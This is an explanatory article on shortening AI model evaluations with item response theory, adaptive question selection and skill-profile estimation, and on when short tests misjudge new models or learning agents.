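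According to *Attribute Discrimination Index-Based Method to Balance Attribute Coverage*, simulation studies found that Cheng's rule did better than the unweighted and entropy rules in most respects. All three rules become slow when there are many skills, because they compare every possible profile for every unused item. With 28 skills, as in the analysis of hard mathematics problems, the tester needs an approximation or a set of prerequisites that rules out most profiles.

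### Choosing questions for several abilities

Some tests measure several graded abilities at once. For two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the two-parameter model becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)))

where k₁ and k₂ are the item's loadings, which set how much each ability counts. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, unlike in DINA.

When a test measures several abilities, the information in an answer is a matrix. Its diagonal shows how much the answer reveals about each ability, and the other entries show how the evidence about different abilities is linked. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that adding up the diagonal doesn't find the item that reduces uncertainty most.

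Suppose a test has gathered 8 units of information about arithmetic and 2 about reading charts, using separate questions for each skill. The standard errors are then 0.35 and 0.71. The tester can ask one more question about either skill. Either question would add 0.56 to the sum of the information matrix's diagonal, although the tester knows much less about chart reading.

A D-optimal choice is the question that makes the determinant of the total information matrix as large as possible, which shrinks the joint region of plausible values for the two abilities. Here the determinant is the product of the two information totals. The arithmetic question would raise it from 16 to 17.1 and the chart question would raise it to 20.5, so the tester asks the chart question.

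A V-optimal choice of question minimises the uncertainty of predictions on a specified set of items. If that set contains 95 arithmetic questions and five chart questions, all equally discriminating, an arithmetic question removes about 40% more of the total uncertainty than a chart question. The tester then asks about arithmetic, even though an unexpected gap is more likely to go unnoticed in chart reading.

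A good question for estimating the overall score may be a poor one for finding a missing skill, and this is even clearer with an item that depends equally on arithmetic and chart ability. A model with an arithmetic ability of 1 and a chart ability of −1 has the same chance of passing that item as a model with 0 on both. With hundreds of such items, a tester could estimate the average of the two abilities very precisely but would learn nothing about the difference between them. The average largely determines the score on a benchmark with equal numbers of arithmetic and chart questions. To find the weakness in charts, the tester needs questions that depend on one ability more than the other.

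Krumdick and colleagues use V-optimal selection because they want to predict scores on other tasks. Their statistical model includes a general ability that affects every item and three more specific abilities, and they expect the selection rule to favour items that reveal general ability. After 16 adaptively chosen items, their predictions for 112 unseen tasks had an average error below seven percentage points. But 16 items cannot test an AI model separately on 112 tasks, so a weakness confined to a single task would probably go unnoticed.

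Estimating several abilities instead of one doesn't always help. In early experiments for *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, it gave worse results than estimating one ability separately for each benchmark. But Krumdick and colleagues found that several abilities predicted performance on unseen tasks better than one. The two projects had different goals and item banks, so neither result shows which approach is better for diagnosis.

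The selection rule can also account for the price of each question. With GPT-4o, the average question from one table-reading task costs 60 times as much as the average question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide a question's expected information by its expected number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and choose the question with the highest ratio. A tester can do the same for skill profiles by dividing the expected drop in entropy by the expected cost.

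When only one skill matters, the tester can choose questions that reduce the uncertainty about that skill and treat the others as nuisance parameters. *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration* describes a general version of this, called Dₛ-optimality. This method still accounts for the other skills, because failing a question that needs both arithmetic and chart reading reveals more about a model's arithmetic if the tester already knows that the model can read charts.

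If every skill matters, the rule for choosing items should match the rule for stopping the test. Paap and Braeken (2020), in *Increasing test efficiency in between-item multidimensional computerized adaptive testing*, note that many tests choose items to improve precision over all skills together but stop only when each skill is measured precisely enough on its own. Such a test may keep adding information about skills that have already met the target. If the target is a standard error of 0.3 on every skill, the tester can avoid this by choosing the next item from those that measure a skill whose standard error is still above 0.3.

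## How few questions are enough in practice?

Published short tests range from six questions to several hundred, depending largely on whether the test is meant to recover a benchmark score, a ranking of models or a skill profile. Using ten questions from a 1,000-question benchmark cuts the number of questions by 99% even if the tester draws them at random, so a large reduction is no evidence for an adaptive method. A fair evaluation compares the adaptive method with the same number of random questions.

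*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks to find how few questions reproduce the full ranking. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an adaptive version of a Chinese medical exam. The table compares their results with those of four other studies.

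| Study | What the short test recovers | Models and items | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | Scores on 112 other tasks | 65 models, 109,564 items | Error below 7 points after 16 items (141,000 tokens) | Almost 400,000 tokens for the same error |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Score on one safety benchmark | Up to 192 models, 5,067 items in eight benchmarks | 18–34% less error than random after 10 items, on three benchmarks | As good or better by 50 items on five of eight |
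| Zheng and colleagues | Ability on one medical exam | 38 models, 2,815 items | Error of 0.150 after 37 items | Error of 0.174 |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | Ranking of ten models | 29–82 models, 100–11,435 items per benchmark | Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 after 6–78 items, on five of six benchmarks | 0.73–0.92 at the same lengths |
| Balkır and colleagues | Ranking of four models | 21 models, five benchmarks | Kendall correlation of 0.75 with 2% of the items | 0.62 |
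| Arda and colleagues | Skill profile | 3,811 models, 9,523 items | Agreement of 0.53 after 100 items | 0.45 |

### Predicting a score

Krumdick and colleagues calibrated on 55 of their 65 models and tested the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits. They used each new model's answers to items from 16 tasks to predict its scores on 112 other tasks. The average error was below seven percentage points after 16 items and below six after 128. Some of that error is unavoidable because each task's score comes from 128 items. Even a tester who knew that a model's true pass rate was 70% would miss its observed score by about three points on average.

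The 112 tasks were new to the ten models, but the 55 calibration models had answered them, so the tester already knew how hard the items were. In a harder test, Arda and colleagues left two whole benchmarks out of the training data, one on multi-step reasoning and one on following instructions. Their method did no better than chance at predicting which of those items a model would pass.

When Krumdick and colleagues took into account how many tokens each question uses, the test needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach an error of seven points. Simply picking the questions that use the fewest tokens worked much worse, because many of them provide little information. Accounting for token use also changed what the test covered. The original rule often selected intermediate algebra, which takes many tokens to test. Under the new rule, algebra was no longer among the most-used tasks, and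 short general-knowledge questions appeared more often. That is sensible for predicting average scores, but it makes a gap in algebra easier to miss.

Adaptive selection has a smaller advantage over random choice on a single benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it reduced error by 18% to 34% at ten questions on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. If error falls with the square root of the number of questions, ten adaptive questions are worth about 15 to 23 random ones. At 25 questions, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. It lasted longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks, where random choice needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones. The two methods converged after 100 questions.

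Random choice catches up partly because the supply of good items is limited. Spagliardi and colleagues note that one of their benchmarks has few items that separate models sharply. An adaptive test uses these early, while a growing random sample gradually picks them up by chance. A random sample also has the same mix of questions as the benchmark, so its percentage correct must approach the full score as it grows. If the most discriminating items measure something slightly different from the rest, asking more of them won't remove the resulting error.

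A fixed short test is simpler to run because every model gets the same questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three safety factors. The fixed test clearly beat random sets of the same size for refusal strictness (an error of 0.047 versus 0.062). The gain was smaller for truthfulness (0.041 versus 0.048) and almost zero for contextual harm (0.065 versus 0.067).

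Zheng and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the medical exam's items from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students, so the shortage of AI models for calibration was not a problem. Each adaptive test stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached 0.3. This took 23 items for some models with abilities near the student average but 73 for the best model, because the bank has few items hard enough for it. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

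However, these results look too good. The error of 0.150 is only half the standard error at which the tests stopped. The adaptive test also put all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, although neighbouring models were only 0.08 apart on average. One model in the published results passed 62.5% of its adaptive items but received a lower ability estimate than another that passed 43%, which is hard to explain when the items differ so little in difficulty. The results need checking against the item-by-item answers before anyone relies on them.

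### Recovering a ranking

Very few questions can be enough to rank models. Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at a time, calibrated the test on the rest, and compared the short test's ranking of the ten with the full test's ranking. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts covering 314 kinds of risk, six adaptively chosen prompts gave a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 prompts, random selection reached 0.93.

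A correlation of 0.90 is a fairly loose standard for ten models. If the first model swaps places with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every model is in the wrong place but the correlation is still 0.94.

Adaptive choice did badly on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions. It was ahead of random choice after 19 items (0.71 compared with 0.46), but random choice reached 0.90 after about 556 items and 0.97 after 3,000, when adaptive choice was still at 0.82. Poor calibration is a likely cause. Only 29 models had answered SafetyBench, which left 19 models for estimating the discrimination of thousands of items, so many of the items the adaptive rule favoured probably had high estimates only by chance. A fixed test that drew equally from four levels of difficulty reached 0.91 at the same length.

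The two safety studies reached different results on whether choosing items adaptively is better than choosing them at random on HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues found no advantage with 17 items, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear one with ten. The second study calibrated on roughly twice as many models and measured error in the score instead of the ranking. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

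All these tests score each answer as right or wrong. Summaries and translations usually get a graded score, which Balkır and colleagues treat as normally distributed around the score μ that the model's ability and the item's difficulty predict. The variance is kμ(1 − μ), where k measures noise, and the information in one answer is approximately

I = μ(1 − μ) / k

With k = 1, a graded answer is as informative as a right-or-wrong answer to an item with a discrimination of 1. In eight of the nine tested combinations of dataset and scoring method, k was below 0.5, so each graded answer was more than twice as informative as a right-or-wrong answer to such an item.

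The resulting rankings were only moderately better than those from random items at the same cost. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Four models form six pairs, so a correlation of 0.75 means that about 5.3 pairs were in the right order on average, compared with 4.9 for random choice. The method's certainty estimates were more impressive. When the method classified two models as clearly ordered, the order was correct 99% of the time.

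The length of a model's reasoning could also provide evidence, as response times can in human testing. Suppose that short reasoning precedes 80% of right answers from models with a skill and 40% of right answers from models without it. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, a right answer after short reasoning raises the probability of the skill from 0.5 to 0.90, compared with 0.82 if the tester ignores length. The tester would need to compare the length with that model's usual length, since some models write at length about everything.

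### How SkillEval estimates a profile

SkillEval is the most direct test of how many questions a skill profile needs. Arda and colleagues build the profiles in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each item and names two to four skills that it needs, such as factoring polynomials or tracking objects through a story. This produced 13,276 different phrases.
2. An embedding model and a clustering method merge similar phrases into 100 skills, which form the columns of the Q-matrix.
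3. A neural network learns a level for each model on each skill. For every skill an item needs, the network compares the model's level with the item's difficulty, then combines these differences into a chance of passing. Its weights cannot be negative, so a higher skill level never lowers the predicted chance.

Three annotators checked 780 of the skill labels and accepted 84% by majority vote, but they didn't look for skills that the labels had left out. About a third of the skills have fewer than ten items. When Arda and colleagues trained the network five times, the levels on each skill correlated at 0.96 between runs, so the levels depend little on chance in training.

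Stable levels could still reflect little more than a model's general strength. To check this, Arda and colleagues measured how well a model's level on a skill predicted its accuracy on new items for that skill, after controlling for simpler scores. The correlation was 0.35 after controlling for overall accuracy, 0.14 after controlling for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and 0.02 after controlling for accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. So a tester with thousands of answers could learn nearly as much from accuracy on the subtasks as from the skill levels.

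### The test on 200 new models

To see what a short test recovers, Arda and colleagues trained the network on 3,048 models, froze it and estimated profiles for 200 other models. They drew the questions from a pool of 7,618 items and used another 1,905 only to check the predictions.

Each new model starts with the average profile of the 3,048. This prior also records which skills tend to go together. If models that are good at algebra are usually good at geometry, a right answer in algebra raises the estimate for geometry as well. The adaptive test then picks the unused item with the highest value of

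p(1 − p) × (number of skills the item needs)

where p is the predicted chance of passing. An item that needs three skills and has a 20% chance of success gets 0.48, ahead of a single-skill item with a 50% chance, which gets 0.25. The rule therefore favours compound items, which are poor at showing which skill is missing. It also has no term for how uncertain each skill still is, so it may keep asking about skills that the test has already measured well.

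Arda and colleagues use two measures of success. Score error is the average difference between a model's predicted and actual scores on the five benchmarks. Profile agreement compares the short test's skill levels with reference levels estimated from all 7,618 answers without the prior. It is the correlation between the two sets of levels across the 200 models, calculated for each skill and averaged over the 100 skills. An agreement of 1 would mean that the short test reproduces the models' relative positions on every skill.

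| Answers | Score error, random | Score error, adaptive | Score error, plain percentage | Agreement, random | Agreement, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.202 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.217 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain percentage is calculated directly from the random answers, without a statistical model. For a benchmark with no answers yet, the starting prediction is used instead. With 20 answers, this method does much worse than asking no questions. For example, only about one of 20 random items comes from the instruction-following benchmark, so an AI model's estimated score there is usually 0% or 100%.

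Choosing questions adaptively beat choosing them at random at every test length, on both measures. But an agreement of 0.53 is modest. Squared, it means that the short adaptive test accounts for only about 28% of the variation between models on a typical skill, compared with 20% for a random test. Noise in the reference levels may explain part of the shortfall, since many skills have few items even in the full pool.

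Agreement may also overstate how specific the short profiles are. It is already 0.30 after five answers, but five items test at most about 20 of the 100 skills. The levels for the other 80 or more come entirely from the prior and its correlations between skills. A test that measured only general strength would get some agreement on every skill, because strong models tend to be above average on most of them. A stricter measure would first subtract each model's average level, then check whether the remaining strengths and weaknesses match.

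### How much of the accuracy comes from the prior?

Before seeing any of a new model's answers, SkillEval predicts the same benchmark scores for every model, and these predictions are off by 9.5 percentage points on average. This error would be larger for a more varied group of models. Using all 7,618 answers lowers the error to 4.2 points, so even a complete test removes only 5.3 points. Answers to 20 randomly chosen questions remove 2.0 of those 5.3 points, and choosing the 20 questions adaptively removes another 1.4.

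The results of Krumdick and colleagues also support this conclusion. When they tested a single benchmark, two adaptively chosen answers predicted the score with an average error of 8.5 points. Two answers alone can only give a score of 0%, 50% or 100%, which would be wrong by 29 points on average for a model that passes 70% of items. The adaptive method is more accurate because it also uses other models' results, which show how hard the items are and which scores are common. This information matters less as answers accumulate. After two answers, a simple percentage adjusted towards the average of other models had an error of 15.2 points, compared with 8.5 for the adaptive method. After 128 answers, the errors were 4.1 and 3.4 points.

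Relying on the prior is usually harmless when the goal is a score, because most new models resemble earlier ones, but in a diagnosis it can hide the unusual gap that the tester is looking for. Suppose algebra and arithmetic levels each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8, and a model is 1.5 above average in algebra. Before it answers any arithmetic questions, its estimated arithmetic level based on the prior is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. This estimate is as informative as five well-matched arithmetic questions with a discrimination of 1.5. If the model's arithmetic is actually below average, its first few wrong answers will only partly correct the estimate.

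SkillEval needs fewer answers to recover scores than to recover profiles. Twenty adaptive answers remove almost two thirds of the score error that the full pool can remove. Between 200 and 500 answers, the score error falls only from 0.048 to 0.046, while agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.66. A score is easier to recover because it averages over many skills. If 100 skill levels each had an independent error of 0.2, their average would have an error of 0.02.

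Even a model's answers to the full pool reveal little about which items it will fail. When every model had the same starting profile, Arda and colleagues' predictions already had an AUROC of 0.68 (0.5 is chance), because some items are easier for all models. After all 7,618 answers, the AUROC was 0.69. The network estimates item difficulty from the text, and imprecision in those estimates may limit this figure. But if the profiles captured large differences between models in what they can and cannot do, the AUROC should have risen more.

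The number of questions needed for a profile therefore depends mainly on the number of skills. If each of 100 skills needs three answers, and a question tests 1.5 skills on average, the test needs about 200 questions. A developer who cares about only ten skills could ask three single-skill questions on each, 30 in total. Three answers per skill still leave some errors, as in the finance test, so any skill that affects a decision is worth testing with more questions.

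## When does a short test misjudge a new model?

Most short tests rely on item difficulties and discriminations estimated from earlier models. These estimates suit a new model only if the same items are hard for it. Suppose the earlier models multiplied large numbers without tools, so long multiplications have an estimated difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. A new model can run code and gets all of them right, but its ability on everything else is average, at 0. After five long multiplications, its most likely ability under the two-parameter model with the usual prior is about 2.5. The tester then expects it to pass 90% of other items with a difficulty of 1 and the same discrimination, but it passes 18%.

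A short test can misjudge a new model even when its difficulty estimates accurately predict existing models' answers. Truong and colleagues estimated Rasch difficulties for 22 datasets from the answers of 183 models, then predicted answers they had set aside. The average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the answers used in the fit. That is a good result for those 183 models, but different items could be hard for a model that works differently.

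### Models stronger than the calibration models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of predicting a model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 questions. The study used 19 benchmarks, each with item-by-item results for at least 84 models. The first experiment calibrated the methods on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. The second calibrated them on the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

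| Method | Similar models, 50 answers | Stronger models, 50 answers | Stronger models, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Random items with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression predicts a full score from 50 answers, using weights fitted to the calibration models. It was one of the best methods for models similar to those and one of the worst for stronger ones, and 150 more answers barely helped. A likely reason is that it doesn't use answers to items that every calibration model failed. For example, every calibration model might fail the hardest 40 items of a 100-item benchmark. If a new model passes 30 of those and all of the other 60, it scores 90%. The regression gives the hardest 40 no weight, because the calibration models'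 results on them don't vary, so it predicts about 60%.

Item response models have a related problem when every calibration model fails an item, because the answers show that the item is hard but put no upper limit on its difficulty. Even so, the item response method did only slightly worse than the plain percentage at 50 answers. It fell further behind at 200, because more answers make the plain percentage more accurate but don't correct errors in the item parameters.

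Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain percentage on average for stronger models, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts with the percentage correct on a random sample and adjusts for how easy that sample was. Suppose a model passes 35 of 50 random items from a bank of 1,000, or 70%. A regression fitted to those 50 answers predicts the model's chance of passing each item from how the calibration models did on it. If the average prediction is 70% for the sample but 64% for the other 950 items, the sample was probably too easy. AIPW adds 95% of the difference, −5.7 points, giving 64.3%. Adding ten points to every prediction wouldn't change the result, so some kinds of bad calibration don't affect the estimate. If the calibration models' results don't help predict the new model's, the correction is close to zero and the estimate is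 about as good as the plain percentage.

The second experiment is harder than most real releases because it skips a fifth of the models between the two groups, while a developer usually has results for models just below the new one. None of the 11 methods is adaptive, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy an adaptive test would lose.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling with twice as many answers beats every other method, even for similar models, but their averages support this only for stronger models. For similar models, the error was 3.3 points with 100 random answers and 2.9 with the plain regression on 50 answers. For stronger models, the error was 3.1 points with 100 random answers, and no method did better than 4.0 with 50.

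Random items can also be used to check an adaptive test. Suppose the adaptive test implies that a model would pass 70% of the whole bank. If the tester then asks 20 random items, the model should get about 14 right, with a standard deviation of about two. Nine or fewer would be a strong reason to distrust the estimate. A check of this size reveals errors of about 20 points. Detecting an error of 13.6 points, the regression's average error for stronger models, would take about 45 random items.

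### Models without close neighbours

A model can be hard to predict for reasons other than its strength. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covers 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method adds the model's average level, the benchmark's average level and a correction based on two factors. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. But the error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times the error for the easiest.

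Chance probably widened the 40-fold range, because the range compares the two most extreme models and some models had as few as 15 known scores. The overall pattern is more reliable. Predictions were worse for models with low scores and for models that don't reason step by step before answering. They also got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more, and when they hid more of the target's scores. The effect of removing models from the target's company did not reach their threshold for significance.

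Strong models were easier to predict here but harder in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment. Both results are consistent with predictions being poor for models that differ from the ones already tested. Most of the 84 models here are recent, and many are among the strongest available, so a strong model has plenty of similar models in the data, while a small one such as Llama 3.2 1B has few. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, the calibration data included no models as strong as the ones being predicted.

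Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a realistic test on 27 models, predicting each one's scores with data only from models released before it. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.8 points, and with ten it was 2.6. These figures understate the median error on the scores the method had to predict, because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 published scores, ten of them known, 40% of the "predictions" are exact by definition.

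The tester should report a wider interval for a model with few similar models to compare it with. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate the risk of each prediction from how much several prediction methods disagree and how many similar models and benchmarks there are. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk and 3.1 points for the lowest 60%. They also use the risk to calculate a 90% interval with a conformal method, which bases the width on earlier errors. For example, if 90% of comparable earlier predictions were within nine points of the actual score, the interval is the prediction plus or minus nine points.

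Such an interval is reliable only if the new model is similar to the models whose errors set its width. For the regression above, the average error rose from 2.9 points for similar models to 13.6 for stronger ones, so intervals based on the smaller errors would be much too narrow for the stronger models. A tester can prepare for this by setting aside the newest or strongest models, predicting their scores from the others and basing the interval's width on those errors.

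### An agent that keeps changing

In product development, the "new model" is often last week's system with a different prompt or tool. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run in full. The study used 287 runs from the first 28 days to calibrate short versions of the benchmark, and 287 runs from the next 24 days to test them. The table gives the average error in the pass rate, in percentage points.

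| Questions | Random | Fixed set, spread over difficulties | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With 50 questions or fewer, the adaptive test that measured one ability did worse than a test of randomly chosen questions. The adaptive test that measured several abilities was the most accurate at every length, so choosing questions adaptively wasn't the problem. One number probably can't describe versions of an agent that improve at some tasks and get worse at others. A one-ability test also picks questions only by difficulty, and a small set of questions picked this way may overrepresent a few kinds of task.

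Two other methods failed. One grouped questions with similar past results and asked one from each group. With 200 or more questions, it was less accurate than choosing questions at random. She and Lin suggest that versions of one agent may produce too few distinct patterns of answers to calibrate on.

The second, caching, skips questions that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails and reuses the usual result. In its most aggressive form, it ran 20% of the benchmark and had an error of 7.4 points, compared with 2.9 for about the same number of random questions. Some of this error occurs even if the agent never changes. Suppose the agent passes each of 300 questions 85% of the time and caching counts them all as passes. That adds 45 passes, or about nine points on a 519-question benchmark. If the agent has changed, reusing old results also hides the change. Because much of this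 error is the same for every run, caching still ranked the runs about as well as random questions did.

She and Lin deployed the fixed set, which is simpler to run than an adaptive test and lets developers compare versions question by question. To build it, they sorted the questions by Rasch difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. The set worked well without recalibration on 299 runs of agents from five other families. With 200 questions, its error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for random questions. But with 50 questions, it did worse than random questions on two of the five families. Its error was 5.7 points against 5.2 on one, and 5.5 against 4.2 on the other, which had only 12 runs.

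Calibrating on just 14 runs from a single day gave almost the same error with 200 questions as calibrating on the full four weeks. She and Lin acknowledge that this may only mean the agent changed little from day to day. They recommend recalibrating after any substantial change to the model, prompts, tools or the software that runs the agent, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. An occasional full run shows how far the short test has drifted. These checks concern the overall pass rate, and She and Lin didn't measure how often a short test misses a drop in performance that developers would want to catch.

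### Too few calibration models

Even if a new model resembles the old ones, a small calibration sample can produce high discrimination estimates for the wrong items. In the split-half experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the top items on AdvBench and HarmBench kept only 28% and 38% of their estimated discrimination, respectively. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so a well-matched item with 28% of its estimated discrimination provides about 8% of the expected information. The true standard error of a test made of such items would be about 3.6 times the calculated one.

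Regularisation reduces this problem by adding a prior that makes extreme values improbable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior for discrimination, which also rules out negative values, and a normal prior for difficulty. With these priors, the top items kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination, while the estimates for most other items hardly changed. By the same calculation, the true standard error would still be about 1.5 and 1.3 times the calculated one. A tester can avoid the remaining bias by using half of the models to choose items and the other half to estimate those items' discrimination.

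Another remedy is to use question difficulties estimated from a larger sample of models. Truong and colleagues have published their estimates for the 22 datasets, so a laboratory that uses one of them doesn't have to run 183 models itself.

A tester can predict a new item's difficulty from its text. To do this, the tester converts each calibrated item into a list of numbers that represents its content, then fits a regression from those numbers to the known difficulties. The tester can also combine the prediction with an estimate based on a few models' answers. If the prediction is 1 and the estimate from the answers is 2, each with a standard error of 0.8, the combined estimate is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.57.

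Published results for text-based methods are mixed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an average error of 2.9% for Scales++, which chooses items by the cognitive demands of their content, without any answers from earlier models. SkillEval, which estimates difficulty from text, did no better than chance on the two benchmarks left out of its training. If a regression is trained on earlier models' answers, its predictions reflect what was hard for those models. If long multiplications were hard for them, it will predict that a newly written one is hard even for a model that can run code. Ratings based on human performance, as in ADeLe, don't depend on earlier models, but items that are hard for people may be easy for an AI system.

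### Defective items

Some items measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues report in the first version of the ATLAS paper that 3% to 6% of items in five benchmarks had negative discrimination, meaning stronger models were less likely to pass them. They attribute this to annotation errors, such as a wrong answer key. An item could also have negative discrimination if only the stronger models reach a plausible but wrong answer.

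A few bad items can change the results of a short diagnostic test, though they would matter little in a long one. If 5% of items are defective and a test uses three random items for each skill, about 14% of skills have at least one bad item. In a profile of 70 skills, that is about ten. When a skill counts as present after two right answers out of three, a wrong answer key on one item means the model must get both of the others right.

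Errors in the answer key matter most for the best models. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have a wrong key and a model gives the true answer 98% of the time. It fails about 19 of the correctly keyed items, and the scorer marks it wrong on about 29 of the miskeyed ones, so about 60% of its recorded failures come from the answer key. An adaptive test based on the Rasch model can make this worse. The Rasch model ignores differences in discrimination, so an item that nearly every AI model is marked wrong on looks very hard, and the test selects such items for a very strong model.

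To filter out bad items, Li and colleagues remove those where the correlation between passing the item and the total score is below 0.1. This catches many wrong answer keys, but a rare skill unrelated to the rest of the benchmark could also produce a low correlation, so a tester should read the rejected items before discarding them. Li and colleagues also remove items that more than 95% of models pass, because these do little to separate models. Some of these easy items are worth keeping for a diagnosis, because they would reveal that a new model lacks a basic skill that almost every earlier model had.

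### Related items

The formula for the standard error adds up the information from each answer. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong essay about diminishing returns from benchmark items, explains that this is correct only if ability is the sole reason answers to different items are correlated. Five questions about the same chart violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the chart may fail all five.

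Suppose a test has n items in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group after accounting for ability. The test is then worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With 20 items in four groups of five and a ρ of 0.3, that is about nine. If each item is well matched and has a discrimination of 1.5, the formula for independent items gives a standard error of 0.30, but the true value is about 0.44. The test would also stop too early if its target were 0.30.

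Weak correlations can matter even more if they connect every item. With a ρ of 0.1 between all pairs, 20 items give about as much information as seven independent ones, and 100 give about as much as nine. Adding more items can never raise this above ten. Such correlations can arise when a benchmark needs several skills but the tester fits only one ability. Fitting several abilities removes the part of the correlation that comes from this mismatch.

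The essay's remedy is to multiply the calculated information by a deflation factor, a number below 1. A tester can estimate the factor by comparing calculated and actual errors on models left out of the calibration. ATLAS's errors on HellaSwag were about twice as large as its standard error implied, so the factor there would be about a quarter. This estimate reflects errors from every source, including poor calibration, so it is useful as a correction but doesn't measure how closely related the items are.

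Designers can also prevent the problem by using only one question from each chart, text or template, or by scoring all the questions that share one as a single question. If a model misreads a chart and fails three questions about it, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than three, so the questions for each skill in a skill profile should come from unrelated material.

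## What if the system learns while it is being tested?

An agent that keeps notes can use what it learned on one question to answer the next, so it may be more capable at the end of a test than at the start. A model may also have learned from the test before taking it, if the questions or answers were in its training data. Either kind of learning can make an ordinary test misleading, but some tests are designed to measure how well a system learns.

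### When ability rises during the test

Suppose an agent starts with an ability of 0 and gains 0.05 with each of 40 items. Every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The agent's chance of passing an item rises from 50% at the start to about 88% at the end, when its ability is close to 2. It passes about 71% of the items overall.

A tester who assumes a fixed ability gets an estimate of about 0.9 with a standard error of 0.35, so the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.6 and excludes both the starting ability and the final one. The standard error is about right for the agent's average ability during the session, but it is much too small if the estimate is used for the agent's ability with an empty memory or a full one.

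The rise in ability is hard to detect in a single test. If the tester estimates a starting ability and a rate of gain from the 40 answers, the rate has a standard error of about 0.03 per item, so a true rate of 0.05 could easily be mistaken for chance. Unlike a person, an AI agent can take the test again from the same starting state. Nine runs, each with the items in a new random order, would reduce the standard error to about 0.01.

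Learning also distorts skill profiles. Suppose a model fails three arithmetic items, works out the method and passes the next three. With a prior of 0.5, a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, DINA gives only a 15% probability that the model has the skill, because it ignores the order of the answers. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method used in tutoring software, adds a chance of learning the skill after each item. If that chance is 10%, the same six answers give a probability of 95%.

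Learning is hard to detect with an adaptive test. As the agent improves, the test gives it harder items, so its pass rate stays near one half. The rise in difficulty isn't proof of learning, because it also happens when a strong model with fixed ability starts on items that are too easy for it.

If the tester also uses the answers to calibrate the items, it is hard to tell whether the agent has learned or the items are easy. Halfway through the example above, the agent's ability has risen to 1, so it passes an item of difficulty 1 half the time. A tester who assumes the ability is still 0 will conclude that the item's difficulty is 0. If the adaptive test always gives hard items late, more data won't correct the mistake. The tester needs to give the same items early to some copies of the agent and late to others.

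### How much do agents with memory learn?

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without memory. In *Just-in-Time Memory*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents long series of tasks and saved complete records of their attempts. Before each new task, a search retrieved records of similar tasks, and a language model called the curator turned them into a short briefing. A second language model, the executor, read the briefing and attempted the task. The executor's weights never changed and the memory started empty, so anything the executor gained from earlier tasks must have come through the briefings.

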